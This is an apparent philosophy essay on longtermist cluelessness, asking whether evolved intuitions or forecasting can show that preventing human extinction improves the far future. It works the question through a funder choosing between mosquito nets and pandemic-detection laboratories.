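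DiGiovanni argues that judgements about the whole future are backed by neither an understanding of what shapes it nor a record of success. To know whether an action makes the future better in total, a person would have to understand whether one set of values could become permanent, how people would treat one another after settling other planets, what AI systems more capable than humans would do, and much else that nobody has observed. No strategy has a record of success either, because nobody has seen how any strategy affected the welfare of everyone who will ever live.

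He argues that the unknown effects make the range of reasonable estimates too wide, not that they are mostly bad. Suppose a person's evidence allows any value from +2 to +6 for the effect of giving a hungry friend lunch, judged by how the friend's day goes. Every value in that range is positive, so giving lunch is a good idea even though its exact value is unclear. But if the range for an action's effect on the whole future runs from −40 to +60, the person cannot say whether the action is good.

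A commenter asked DiGiovanni whether his standard implies that we can't tell which would do more for everyone's welfare, torturing one's family or giving $100 to a shrimp welfare charity. DiGiovanni accepted that this is unclear, but said that other moral norms, including a person's conscience, still forbid the torture. Many people will find it hard to believe that the answer is unclear, and they could treat that as evidence that his standard is too strict.

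The commenter thought that the effects of most actions shrink over time, so the comparison depends on near-term effects, which people understand better. If so, intuitions tested on everyday problems are good enough, but the funder would have little reason to think about the far future at all. DiGiovanni replied that people alive today might help lock the world into a lasting state, such as one in which a particular set of values becomes permanent, and that it would be overconfident to treat the chance of this as negligible. Longtermists make the same claim when they argue that people can influence the far future.

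Both conditions hold much better for narrower questions about the asteroid system. Physicists have understood for centuries how objects move in space, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft struck the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. An experienced engineer's hunch that a design will work deserves some trust, but the engineer has no special insight into whether the people it saves will make the universe a happier place.

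### Considerations that reversed earlier verdicts

DiGiovanni thinks the record on large-scale questions is worse than no record, because people who try to improve the world as a whole have repeatedly discovered considerations that seem to turn a good plan into a bad one. In one of his examples, telling people how intelligent farm animals are looks like a good way to reduce suffering on factory farms. But if people respond by replacing beef or pork with chicken, many more animals may suffer, because it takes over a hundred chickens to provide as much meat as one cow.

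Another example is the effort to warn people that advanced AI could cause human extinction. The warnings seemed plainly useful to those who first gave them, but they may also have excited people about the technology and helped bring about the companies that now compete to build it. If more of the people who heard the warnings went on to make AI powerful than to make it safe, the warnings could have increased the danger.

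Greaves and MacAskill raised a similar worry about their own view in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). They imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, whose best opportunity may have been to help start the scientific and industrial revolutions sooner. Almost certainly none of them would have thought of it. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, which now looks badly mistaken. Present-day longtermists may be missing something equally important.

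Some of these cases are stronger evidence than others. Researchers can check whether the first example is a real reversal by measuring what people eat after a campaign about farm animals. Nobody can rerun the last two decades without the warnings about AI, and DiGiovanni says only that the warnings might have backfired. A list of reversals also leaves out newly discovered considerations that didn't change the verdict. To learn how often verdicts reverse, someone would have to count those too.

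The frequency matters a great deal. Suppose that *n* important considerations remain undiscovered, and that each independently has a probability *p* of reversing the verdict that people hold when they discover it. The probability that today's verdict matches the final one is

½ × (1 + (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ)

If five considerations are still to come and each has a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, today's verdict has about an 80% chance of matching the final one. If each has a 20% chance, this falls to 54%, hardly better than a coin toss. For the value of preventing extinction, nobody knows how many considerations remain or how likely each is to reverse the verdict, so it is hard to say how much the past reversals should worry the funder.

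Anyone who says the imaginary medieval longtermists were wrong is making a judgement about long-run effects, and DiGiovanni distrusts such judgements. He can reply that he doesn't need to know which verdict was correct. If people in one century are confident that an action improves the far future and people in another are confident that the same action worsens it, at least one group's confidence is misplaced.

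Someone sympathetic to evolved instincts could argue that, in this example, instinct was a better guide than grand theory. A medieval villager who followed an ordinary feeling that it is wrong to kill peaceful strangers would have stayed out of a violent campaign of conversion. But other medieval instincts were worse guides, including the hostility to outsiders that made such campaigns popular, so the villager needed some way of telling which instinct to follow.

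### Ngo and DiGiovanni on unprecedented choices

Richard Ngo and Anthony DiGiovanni debated whether cooperative instincts carry over to new conditions in the comments on *What is integral altruism?* in 2026. DiGiovanni wrote that someone who wants to do what is best for everyone and relies on intuition needs to say why that intuition reliably indicates this. Ngo answered by comparing a person who follows instincts to make their own life go well with one who follows cooperative instincts to make humanity's future go well.

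DiGiovanni's reply about missing feedback was that individuals have evidence about whether their instincts work. For an individual, doing well mostly means surviving in surroundings that are not too extreme. Even someone who knows nothing about evolution can see what happened to other people who trusted similar instincts, or remember their own experience of doing so. In DiGiovanni's view, a complete hermit with no such knowledge would have no reason to trust an instinct and would be lucky if it worked. Instincts about humanity's future lack this kind of support and also have to work in radically new circumstances. He also pointed out that Ngo himself had written about ways the AI safety movement may have backfired.

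Ngo replied that DiGiovanni had exaggerated the difference. Besides emigration to America, his examples of unprecedented choices included how to live in the shadow of the Cold War and whether to genetically engineer one's children. People get only one attempt at such choices, yet they still consider some of what they know relevant.

He agreed that some of the AI safety movement's actions had backfired but said that others had succeeded. He compared the movement to an adolescent organism. What it learns from its early mistakes may matter more than the damage they did. One lesson, in his view, is that people could have avoided many of the mistakes by relying on the right kinds of instinct and habit instead of explicit models.

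DiGiovanni answered that helping small groups cooperate is very different from making the far future better for everyone. He was not sure that the emigrants had more reason to go than to stay, at least if they were thinking far ahead. Even if they did have good reasons, he did not see why instinct should be credited, or why it would track unprecedented consequences so well. He also asked why the lessons were likely to outweigh the damage already done, or the damage from later decisions by people who still understood too little.

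The emigrants' example supports Ngo's view more than DiGiovanni allows. America was new to them, but they already knew about hunger, illness, good land and trustworthy neighbours. They could read letters from people who had gone before, and within a few years they would know whether they had made a good choice. An intuition can work in a strange place if the things that matter there are familiar. It is much less clear that emigration supports intuitions about the far future, where what matters may be unfamiliar and the person judging will never learn the result. Genetic engineering is closer to that case, since parents could see how their own children fared but not how the change affected people ten generations later.

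DiGiovanni also makes a good point about small groups, since instincts that help one group defeat another can endanger everyone. Honesty is easier to defend on a larger scale, because rivals need to believe each other to agree on anything.

Instincts can be useful without predicting anything about the far future, as an example Ngo gives elsewhere in the discussion shows. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, may have sincerely accepted most of effective altruism's stated principles. Ngo thinks he lacked the ordinary ethics that the movement took for granted. In 2023 a jury convicted him of defrauding his customers, and the scandal badly damaged the movement. A strong reluctance to take other people's money would have prevented this, whatever the money might have done for future generations.

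Ngo and DiGiovanni disagree most clearly about how much a movement can learn. Ngo asked whether DiGiovanni would still think people were clueless about founding movements if they had a theory of politics and society as good as 20th-century economics. DiGiovanni said he would, because founding a movement that succeeds in improving the far future is too unlike the cases such a theory would be based on.

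Their answers are compatible if they concern different kinds of success. A movement can find out within a few years whether it changed a law, won over scientists or helped its opponents, and a better theory would help it do so, but it can't find out whether the law made the year 3000 better. The comparison with an adolescent also assumes that early mistakes are survivable, and a movement trying to prevent extinction couldn't learn from a mistake that led to it.

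### How far ahead people can forecast

Forecasting records directly test human judgement about new conditions. A 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' political and economic forecasts with those of less specialised people. Kahneman and Klein report that the highly educated experts were no better at long-term political forecasts than untrained newspaper readers. They attribute this to the unpredictability of the environment. For example, the 20th century would have been very different, in ways nobody could have predicted, if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

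Accuracy depends on how far ahead people look. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that these experts' accuracy declined towards chance about five years out. They also describe a later tournament in which some volunteers, whom the organisers called superforecasters, did consistently better than others. Most of its questions concerned events less than about a year away.

Some slow changes can be predicted further ahead. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 over 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even at short range. This suggests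 Kahneman and Klein were too pessimistic in calling long-term forecasting "simply impossible". But 25 years is very short compared with the periods longtermists care about, and the researchers deliberately chose to study things that rarely change.

In 2022, another project, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought superforecasters and subject experts together for months to discuss dangers to humanity. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. In 2025 the institute scored the project's short-term forecasts. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both had underestimated how fast AI would improve. An AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Accuracy on the short-term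 questions showed no clear relationship with views about extinction, so the scores don't show which group to believe about 2100.

DiGiovanni considers the objection that people might be able to judge long-run effects without modelling them. The evidence is that superforecasters often beat chance with a quick guess about a complicated event, such as when a war will end, without listing all the ways it could happen. He agrees that these results are impressive, and that people can take in complex information more precisely than one might expect. But wars depend on social forces that forecasters have seen many times, while the value of the far future may depend on processes that nobody has thought of.

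To judge an action's total effects, as well as forecasting events, people need to decide how good those events would be and compare the world in which they act with the world in which they don't. One person's action usually makes only a tiny difference to the probability of a global catastrophe.

Small uncertainties can make it unclear whether an action does more good than harm. Suppose a programme to study dangerous viruses has a chance of between one and four in a million of preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone, and a chance of between one and four in a million of causing one. Both estimates are extremely precise by the standards of political forecasting, yet the programme could lower the chance of extinction by as much as three in a million or raise it by the same amount. No forecasting tournament has shown that anyone can estimate such rare effects well enough to tell which.

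## Whether survival is the same as a good future

Even if evolved intuitions were a good guide to what helps humanity survive, the asteroid funder would still need a reason to think humanity's survival is good. Natural selection favours whatever persists, regardless of whether the survivors enjoy their lives or how they treat other beings.

The domestic chicken shows that a species can survive in large numbers while its members live badly. Farmers keep billions of chickens, so few birds have been more successful at leaving descendants. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, report that 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, in conditions that probably make their lives not worth living.

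Many small wild animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die painfully. If a fish lays a million eggs and the population stays the same size, only about two of the young live to breed. Suffering may have helped animals survive, and *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites research on how selection can favour unpleasant experiences. Ignoring a predator can kill an animal, while missing one meal usually doesn't, so selection could have made pain and fear stronger than pleasure. The aversion to ruin that the survival argument recommends might therefore make life worse for those who have it.

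Someone who wants to argue that humanity's survival is valuable could say that it is good in itself, that people will probably make the future good, or that survivors can correct their mistakes.

### Valuing humanity for its own sake

Billions of people will die even if humanity does not go extinct, many of them horribly and too young. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the main difference from extinction seems to be that other people will survive them. Some philosophers think this matters because extinction would prevent so many good lives. Others think humanity is itself valuable and that people should conserve it.

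Samuel Scheffler defends a view of the second sort in his book *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018). In *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) set out his four reasons for caring whether humanity continues. First, people have an interest in its survival, because activities such as medical research would lose much of their point if nobody came afterwards. Second, many people love humanity and would grieve at its end even if their own projects did not suffer. Third, they value art, traditions and friendships, which would all disappear. Fourth, present and future people depend on each other, since later generations need a habitable world and present ones need successors to give their work meaning.

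In a footnote to his January 2026 reply under *An Evolutionary Argument undermining Longtermist thinking?*, Buhler calls such views arbitrary and asks people who hold them to admit that they are not trying to prevent extinction for the good of all sentient beings. Most effective altruists adopted an impartial concern for welfare because favouring one group seemed unfair. Buhler finds it suspiciously convenient to give up that impartiality just when it stops supporting the prevention of extinction.

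The best reply is that attachment ordinarily gives people reasons to act. A man who values a friendship has reasons to help his friend that strangers lack, and he needn't prove that his friend is better than everyone else. According to Meijers and Wolters, Scheffler denies that something's value is by itself a reason to create more of it. A person also has to value the thing, and people can only be attached to what already exists, which includes humanity but not the beings that might replace it.

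In *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Greaves objects that Scheffler's appeal to love of humanity describes people's feelings without justifying them. Someone who asks why future generations matter will also ask why anyone should love humanity. Greaves also thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to rely much on self-interest when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler rejects the reading of his argument as self-interested, and says that people have an interest in humanity's survival partly because future generations already matter to them.

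Johann Frick's version of the view avoids Greaves's first objection because it does not start from anyone's feelings. Fanciullo describes Frick as holding that humanity is valuable for its own sake, and that people who respond properly to this value will be disposed to ensure humanity's survival. But Frick concedes that this disposition can give way when future lives would be very bad.

That concession answers Buhler's charge, but it makes the funder's decision harder. A mother's love for her son is a good reason to protect him, but not to ignore what he does to other children. If humanity's treatment of other beings can also outweigh the value of its survival, the funder again needs some idea of what later people will do.

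However, the funder may need a less precise idea. Suppose the evidence allows any value from −40 to +60 for the effect of humanity's survival on everyone's welfare. Someone who also values humanity's continued existence in itself at 50 gets a total range of +10 to +110, and can say that survival is good. The 50 expresses a norm, so it doesn't need a record of accurate forecasts to support it, even if love of humanity is a by-product of love for one's children. But the range for welfare widens as the number of future beings grows. If it runs from −40 trillion to +60 trillion, a bonus of 50 makes no difference, and a bonus large enough to matter would mean tolerating an enormous amount of suffering for humanity's sake.

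Meijers and Wolters doubt that attachments of this kind matter much. They compare them to the non-moral reasons people in rich countries may have to end global poverty, which are trivial beside the badness of poverty itself. They also suggest a way to strengthen Scheffler's reasons. If people alive today need successors to lead meaningful lives, perhaps they owe it to one another to prevent extinction. This argument does not depend on how the next million years will go, but it gives people little reason to care what happens after their projects have ended.

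The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks that the reasons to prolong the species depend on people's relationships with particular later generations, so other generations will not share them. He argues that at some point it might be better on impartial grounds for humanity to end sooner, even though the people alive then would have very strong reasons to want it to continue. He calls this possibility a tragic conflict.

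Valuing humanity for its own sake fits the surveys better than optimistic longtermism does. Most people want humanity to last but see little benefit in making an already large civilisation ten times larger. Meijers and Wolters note that Scheffler's view may likewise imply that the number of future people does not matter as long as they flourish. A funder who holds this view has a reason to buy the asteroid system, but can't justify its price by counting 100 trillion future lives.

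### Whether people will make the future good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz take the impartial approach and try to estimate whether the future will be good for everyone in it. They assume that if people ever settle other planets, most future beings will live there, because there is so much more room. The table lists some of the considerations they discuss and the judgement calls involved.

| Whose welfare | Reasons for hope | Reasons for worry | What the evidence leaves open |
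|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Most people say they are content, and violence has declined | Reported happiness has risen little, and mental illness is more common | Whether the misery of the worst off outweighs the happiness of the majority |
| Farmed animals | Concern for animals may spread, and substitutes for meat may become cheaper | People have been eating more meat per head for over 50 years | Which trend will last |
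| Wild animals | Later people might find ways to help them | Settlers might take wildlife to other planets | How much an insect's experience counts |
| Digital minds | Their makers could design them to be happy | Their makers might not care how they feel | Whether such minds can feel anything |

Whether a future's total value is positive or negative can depend on a single judgement about how much each creature counts. Brauner and Grosse-Holz modelled a future in which humanity, much as it is now, spreads into space along with its animals. The total is positive if each creature is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if the weight is the square root of that number.

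No experiment can show whether moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons or to its square root, but the choice can determine whether a future is good. Suppose there are 100,000 unhappy insects for every happy person, and a person has a million times as many neurons as an insect. If moral weight is proportional to the number of neurons, the insects together count a tenth as much as the person, so the future is good. Under the square root measure, a person counts as much as 1,000 insects, so the insects outweigh the person by a hundred to one and the future is terrible.

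Brauner and Grosse-Holz have a more general argument for optimism, based on what powerful future beings will want. Those beings might share the values we would hold after long reflection, care about things we would consider neutral, or want exactly what we would most want to prevent. The last possibility seems unlikely, because very few of the vast number of possible aims are the exact opposite of ours. If the future contains many attempts to do what we would consider good and few to do the reverse, it should be good on average. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that only people who give suffering much more weight than happiness should expect the future to be bad.

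This argument leaves out harm that nobody intends. Factory farming, for example, arose because people wanted meat, and the harm to animals was a side effect. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that later people might treat digital minds the same way, as tools whose feelings do not matter. They answer that even slight concern for others could outweigh such harm, because a mind designed for happiness would produce far more happiness than a mind designed for work would produce suffering. This may be true, but nobody knows how to build either kind of mind, or how many people would pay for one whose only purpose was to be happy.

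Natural selection could also make later people less kind. Buhler suggests that civilisations competing to settle space would gain no advantage from caring about the suffering this causes. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider a similar worry about humanity's descendants but still expect them to care about others to a considerable degree. If that expectation is wrong, those best at spreading will control the future, and welfare will depend on the side effects of their expansion.

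Extinction might not leave the universe empty, since another species could evolve on Earth or arrive from elsewhere. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think people should prefer that humans settle space, because human values are probably closer to their own. This mainly gives pessimists a reason to be less troubled by the prospect of humanity surviving, since the alternative might be worse. According to Buhler, visitors able to cross space might be wiser than humans, but they might also have got so far by caring about little except expansion.

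An optimist seems to need only slightly better than even odds that the future will be good to justify spending on preventing extinction. *Axiological Cluelessness* adapts an estimate of what it would cost to reduce the risk of extinction from pandemics, in which extinction would prevent 10¹⁶ years of life. On most versions of the estimate, this spending does more good per dollar than the best global health charities if there is a 50.1% chance that the future will be good on balance. In the model, the extra 0.1 percentage points are worth a thousandth of those years, or 10 trillion, which is 25 times what people alive today would lose in the disaster.

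The same arithmetic makes the spending very harmful if the chance is 49.9%, and nobody can tell these two probabilities apart. The paper explores the view that people are completely ignorant about the distant future and should therefore settle on 50%, which makes the long-run value zero. But this is a case of complex cluelessness, so a range such as 40% to 60% describes the funder's uncertainty better, and the funder can't tell from that range whether the long-run effect is good or bad.

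Chappell points out in the comments on *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls* that uncertainty differs from cluelessness. A person can think the future might go very well or very badly and still be confident that it is good in expectation. Similarly, a casino owner doesn't know who will win each evening but expects a profit. The owner can calculate the odds of roulette, though, while an optimist about the far future has to estimate the odds some other way.

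### Whether survivors can correct mistakes

Option value is the value of keeping choices open for people who may later know more. Extinction is permanent, whereas survivors who find that the future is going badly can change course. Someone who cannot tell whether the future will be good might therefore keep humanity alive and leave the decision to wiser descendants. This seems to avoid all the difficult forecasts, but Buhler thinks it depends on three assumptions:

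1. Later people will be more confident than present people about whether reducing existential risk is good.
2. Their verdict will be correct.
3. The gain from having reduced the risk, if they correctly find that this is good, will be greater than the harm if they correctly find that it is bad.

The first assumption is plausible if knowledge keeps growing, although people can become more confident without becoming wiser. The second requires good values as well as knowledge. The third depends on how much harm occurs before later people act and whether they can still stop it.

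A simple calculation shows what matters most. Suppose that the future is equally likely to be worth +100 or −100 if nobody intervenes. In a bad future, people notice the problem and stop it with probability *q*, after it has already done 5 units of harm. The expected value of survival is then

½ × 100 − ½ × (5*q* + 100(1 − *q*)) = 47.5*q*

Survival is worth 47.5 if people would always stop a bad future, but less than 5 if they would do so only one time in ten. If the chance of a good future is 40% instead of 50%, survival is worth having only if people would stop a bad one more than about 35% of the time. The formula leaves out the ability of people in good futures to recognise and correct disasters.

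*The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* mainly objects that people in a terrible future are unlikely to have the freedom, goodwill and coordination to end it, since otherwise it would probably not have become so terrible. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes, thinks people worry about a future in which something goes wrong and careful, compassionate thinkers never get control, or lose it, and that few worry about a future run by such thinkers. DiGiovanni, also quoted, adds that if people settle distant planets before agreeing on their values, the distances could make it very hard to coordinate afterwards.

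Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree, despite their optimism. They are considering whether to settle space, not whether to end humanity. To decide against settlement for moral reasons, later people would need good values and a sound idea of what it would be like. They would also have to resist strong economic incentives and prevent any group from going ahead. People capable of all this would probably settle space fairly humanely if they chose to.

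They put the option value at 0.07 in a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9. If those figures describe a bell curve centred on zero, people who avoided every bad future without giving anything up would add about 0.22. The estimate implies that later people would gain about a third of that. It is a guess based on other guesses, but it shows how an optimist can accept the argument and still think the option value is small.

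One commenter on the post fears that even thoughtful people could endorse harsh retribution, persecute outsiders or risk enormous suffering in return for enormous happiness. The commenter thinks the option-value argument works best for someone whose own options stay open, and does not trust humanity as a whole to make the same choices. Also, if natural selection gave people a strong wish to survive whatever the consequences, their descendants may inherit it, which would make them poor judges of whether humanity should continue.

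Gloor still gives option value some weight. Future people will know more, and may discover reasons to change their minds about which risks are worst. Some dangers will also remain for them to reduce. If many people come to believe after long reflection that creating happiness matters a great deal, the future will probably contain more happiness. Gloor thinks these points make preventing extinction considerably more important, but not a top priority for someone who is almost sure that reducing suffering matters most.

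In the January 2026 exchange, Buhler's commenter argued that the case for survival doesn't depend on forecasts about welfare, because survival preserves people's ability to act and solve problems. Buhler replied that the argument still depends on what people will do with their options. That is right unless the commenter values human agency for its own sake, in which case the argument is no longer about options and is open to the charge that it is arbitrary.

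The commenter also argued that civilisation would collapse if everyone accepted that they were clueless, so people need some principle that lets them act, and preserving options seemed a good one. Buhler answered that setting aside long-run effects, as he does when he recommends reducing animal suffering, is much easier to justify than keeping humanity going and letting later people decide.

Buhler's solution doesn't lead to collapse, since people who ignore the far future still have plenty of reasons to act. They also have a strong reason to prevent extinction, because such a disaster would kill eight billion people. But this reason is much weaker than the longtermist one, and it has to be weighed against everything else that would save lives now.

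### Whether an action achieves its aim

Keeping options open might be a good aim even if a particular attempt to do so fails or backfires. In later work on unawareness, Buhler uses a distinction from DiGiovanni to assess the aim and the attempt separately. An aim is robust if achieving it makes the future better, counting all effects, including those nobody has thought of. An action is robust if we can expect it to advance that aim, again counting all effects.

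Buhler imagines a longtermist, Lola, who may donate to a campaign for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. If it worked, it could protect later generations from a climate disaster. It might also damage ecosystems, change the likelihood of wars over resources or commit the world permanently to one technology. Lola can try to weigh these effects, but others she hasn't thought of may matter more. Buhler calls her unawareness determinative, because the unknown possibilities decide whether her donation does more good than harm. Someone choosing a present for an old friend is also unaware of many consequences, but those don't matter to the choice.

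Greaves and MacAskill suggest that people in Lola's position can group everything they have not foreseen into a single "catch-all" possibility and give it a probability and a value. Buhler asks how Lola is supposed to choose the value. An insurer can estimate unforeseen losses from the surprises of previous years, but nobody has a record of how attempts to improve the far future turned out. Zero would be as arbitrary as any other number, since there are reasons to expect mostly bad surprises and reasons to expect mostly good ones.

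Greaves and MacAskill also suggest that people who doubt the value of preventing extinction could try to prevent other lasting disasters, such as a permanent tyranny. Buhler replies that any such project will also change the risk of extinction, so doubts about whether survival is good apply to it too. This is a serious problem for a project whose side effects on extinction are large or hard to predict, but less serious if those effects are small compared with the intended one.

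Buhler would be reassured to discover that civilisations which would do more harm than good tended to die out before they industrialised. Humanity has passed that stage, so its survival so far would then be evidence that its future will be good. The survival argument needs a link like this between surviving and doing good, and nobody has found one. The history of the chicken suggests that an industrial civilisation can treat other creatures very badly without endangering itself.

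## How the positions judge a programme that reduces extinction risk

Suppose a funder has $1 billion. A charity that distributes mosquito nets would save 200,000 lives with it, at $5,000 each. A network of laboratories that detects new pandemics early would cut the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000 with the same money. If the funder counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the laboratories save 80,000 lives in expectation, so the nets are better by 120,000 lives.

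Now let the funder count the long future as well. Suppose humanity's survival is worth an extra trillion lives if the future goes well and costs a trillion if it goes badly, and let *p* be the funder's credence that it will go well. The expected value of the laboratories, in lives, is then

80,000 + 10,000,000 × (2*p* − 1)

With a credence of 53%, the long future adds 600,000 lives and the laboratories are worth 680,000, more than three times as much as the nets. With a credence of 45%, it subtracts 1,000,000 and the laboratories are worth −920,000, so funding them would be worse than not spending the money. The laboratories and the nets are worth the same at a credence of 50.6%.

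Buhler and a commenter used the same two credences when they disagreed about whether teaching altruists about longtermism does good. Well-informed people can easily differ by eight percentage points on such a question, and here that difference determines the verdict. Doubling the cost of the laboratories would raise the break-even credence only to 51.6%. The judgement call is even harder to avoid with a larger future, because with a quadrillion lives at stake the break-even credence is within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. The example also leaves out the long-run effects of the nets, which would require a second judgement call.

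A funder who trusts evolved intuitions might treat a strong feeling that humanity must last as evidence that *p* is above 50.6%, even though the feeling is about survival and *p* is about how good life will be afterwards. Buhler's general argument implies that the funder should not settle on any figure for *p*. On Chappell's view, the funder should weigh the reasons for hope and worry and act on the resulting judgement, whatever its evolutionary origin. If the funder judges *p* to be 60%, the laboratories are worth about 2 million lives, ten times as much as the nets.

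### Acting on a slightly reliable hunch

The break-even credence is so close to 50% that the funder seems to need only a weak signal. Suppose the funder starts at exactly 50% and has a hunch that the future will go well. If such hunches are right 51% of the time, the credence rises to 51% and the value of the laboratories rises to 280,000 lives, which is more than the value of the nets.

In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about effective altruism, defends acting on weak signals, using forecasts of political events as evidence. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides Britain would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. Lewis, who knew almost nothing about the politics of the other 27 countries, quickly guessed 10%, and none of them scheduled a referendum.

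Across his forecasts, Lewis has a Brier score of about 0.23, on a measure of error where perfect foresight scores 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.5. The median forecaster on the same questions scored about 0.32. Someone who refused to give a probability until the evidence supported a single value would have turned down bets that Lewis could expect to win. He argues that judging long-run effects is harder than forecasting of this kind but not fundamentally different. Both involve chains of doubtful inferences and considerations that the forecaster may have missed, yet people still beat chance at forecasting, where the results can be checked.

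Lewis admits that his 10% came mostly from how rarely such referendums happen, and nobody knows how often civilisations turn out well. He replies that forecasters often have to go beyond past frequencies. If the press reports that a president's chief of staff may be dismissed, for example, the forecaster must decide whether to raise the chance of dismissal from 10% to 11% or to 67%. This is true, but forecasters can learn from hundreds of earlier questions how far to trust such reports, whereas the funder has no earlier questions of the right kind.

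Lewis agrees that cluelessness is a serious problem, but he thinks it comes from fragile credences. A credence is fragile if further thought or evidence would probably change it, and resilient if not. Most people's credence that a fair coin will land heads is resilient at 50%, but their credence that a larger population helps the far future is fragile. A great deal depends on questions like the second, so Lewis thinks altruists make a grave mistake when they guess at the answers and work on easier, less important questions instead.

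Suppose the funder's credence is 50%, and a study is equally likely to raise it to 53% or lower it to 47%. Without the study, the funder buys the nets and saves 200,000 lives. With the study, the funder has an even chance of finding that the laboratories are worth 680,000 lives and funding them instead. Otherwise, the funder still buys the nets. The average rises to 440,000 lives, so the study adds 240,000, which is more than the nets save. This is a good argument for research into the long-run value of survival, provided the funder can tell whether the research has moved the credence towards the truth.

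### When expected value is a range

DiGiovanni would not let the funder start at exactly 50%. DiGiovanni replaces the single expected value of an action with a range, in four steps:

1. List the kinds of future that people can think of, and add a catch-all for the rest.
2. Describe each kind more specifically, in several ways. "People settle other planets" might mean that they take wildlife with them or leave it behind.
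3. Give each specific future a value, and accept every set of probabilities that the evidence does not rule out.
4. Calculate the action's expected value on each set of probabilities.

The result is an imprecise expected value. DiGiovanni then compares actions by the maximality rule, the permissive rule in Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021). Under this rule, one action is better than another only if it has a higher expected value on every set of probabilities.

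If the evidence allows any credence from 40% to 60%, the laboratories are worth between −1.92 million and 2.08 million lives. Subtracting the 200,000 lives that the nets save leaves a range from −2.12 million to 1.88 million. The range includes zero, so neither option is better than the other.

They aren't equally good either. If they were, one extra life saved on either side would break the tie. Suppose the laboratories also save 1,000 people from ordinary influenza. The range then runs from −2.119 million to 1.881 million, which still spans zero. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. The laboratories would have to save more than 2.12 million extra people to be better than the nets at every credence the funder allows.

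Weak evidence has much the same effect as a mild sweetening. A hunch that is right 51% of the time moves the funder's range from 40–60% to about 41–61%, which still includes the break-even credence of 50.6%. The hunch would have to be right about 61% of the time to lift the whole range above break-even.

In a 2026 summary of his argument, DiGiovanni also questions whether such hunches are more accurate than chance. Success in short-term forecasting is some evidence that they are. But people notice a biased sample of the possibilities, and the direction of the bias is unclear. People who like to act may think more readily of ways a programme could succeed, and people who dislike risk of ways it could backfire. If the spillover account is right, selection might have added another bias. Suppose hunches about the far future could be right anywhere between 45% and 55% of the time. The funder's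 range then widens to about 35–65%, so taking the hunch into account makes the funder less certain.

Others think the range should be much narrower. Greaves and MacAskill, for instance, doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities implies that efforts to reduce risks from AI save as little as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire. He illustrates this with invented numbers, supposing that research on controlling AI systems could lower the chance of a lasting AI takeover by up to two percentage points or raise it by up to one. Because the laboratories could also backfire, by leaking a virus, even a funder who was certain of a good future might be unable to rank them above the nets.

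### Is the conclusion too absurd to accept?

DiGiovanni's summary derives a very general conclusion from three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, people need reason to expect that an ideal version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If their understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect this ideal self to rank either action higher, or to rank the two equally.
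3. For any two actions, people's understanding of the total consequences is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial grounds. DiGiovanni adds that people still have other reasons to act, such as honesty and compassion.

Chappell thinks a conclusion this absurd counts against the argument for it. DiGiovanni repeats his earlier reply to Chappell that an intuition about an action's total effects is not enough to support a verdict on them.

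Chappell's objection is most convincing for extreme actions, such as torturing one's family. It is much less useful for choosing between nets and laboratories, because neither option is absurd.

In the comments on *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"* (Pablo, 2019), Halstead objected that the same reasoning would make people clueless about their own interests, yet nobody concludes that they may as well wander blindly into the road. Max Daniel answered that a person's own future is easier to manage. People can quit a job that turns out badly, but they can't undo the rescue of a drowning child who grows up to be a dictator.

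Daniel accepted that consequences alone give no reason to prefer mosquito nets to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. But he made an exception for avoiding human extinction, and said in 2023 that he still held this view. The exception would favour some programmes like the laboratories, but it relies on a judgement that the optimist and the pessimist disagree about, that humanity's future has positive expected value.

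### Sealed envelopes and money pumps

Some philosophers argue that treating options as incomparable leads to irrational choices. Caspar Hare described one kind of case in 2010. Suppose the funder finds the nets and the laboratories incomparable. One of two sealed envelopes contains a cheque for the nets and the other a cheque for the laboratories, and a coin toss has decided which is which. The right-hand envelope also contains enough money to save one more life. Each cheque is equally likely to be in either envelope, so the funder should surely take the right-hand one.

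But the funder knows that, after seeing the contents, they would not think one extra life made that envelope better than the other. So the funder now has a preference that they would not have with more information. This conflicts with the plausible principle that people should defer to what they would prefer if they knew more. DiGiovanni, who cites similar work by Tarsney and colleagues (2025), replies that such principles don't show which option has better expected consequences, so they can't justify choosing either. He is right about that, but the conflict still counts against accepting incomparability.

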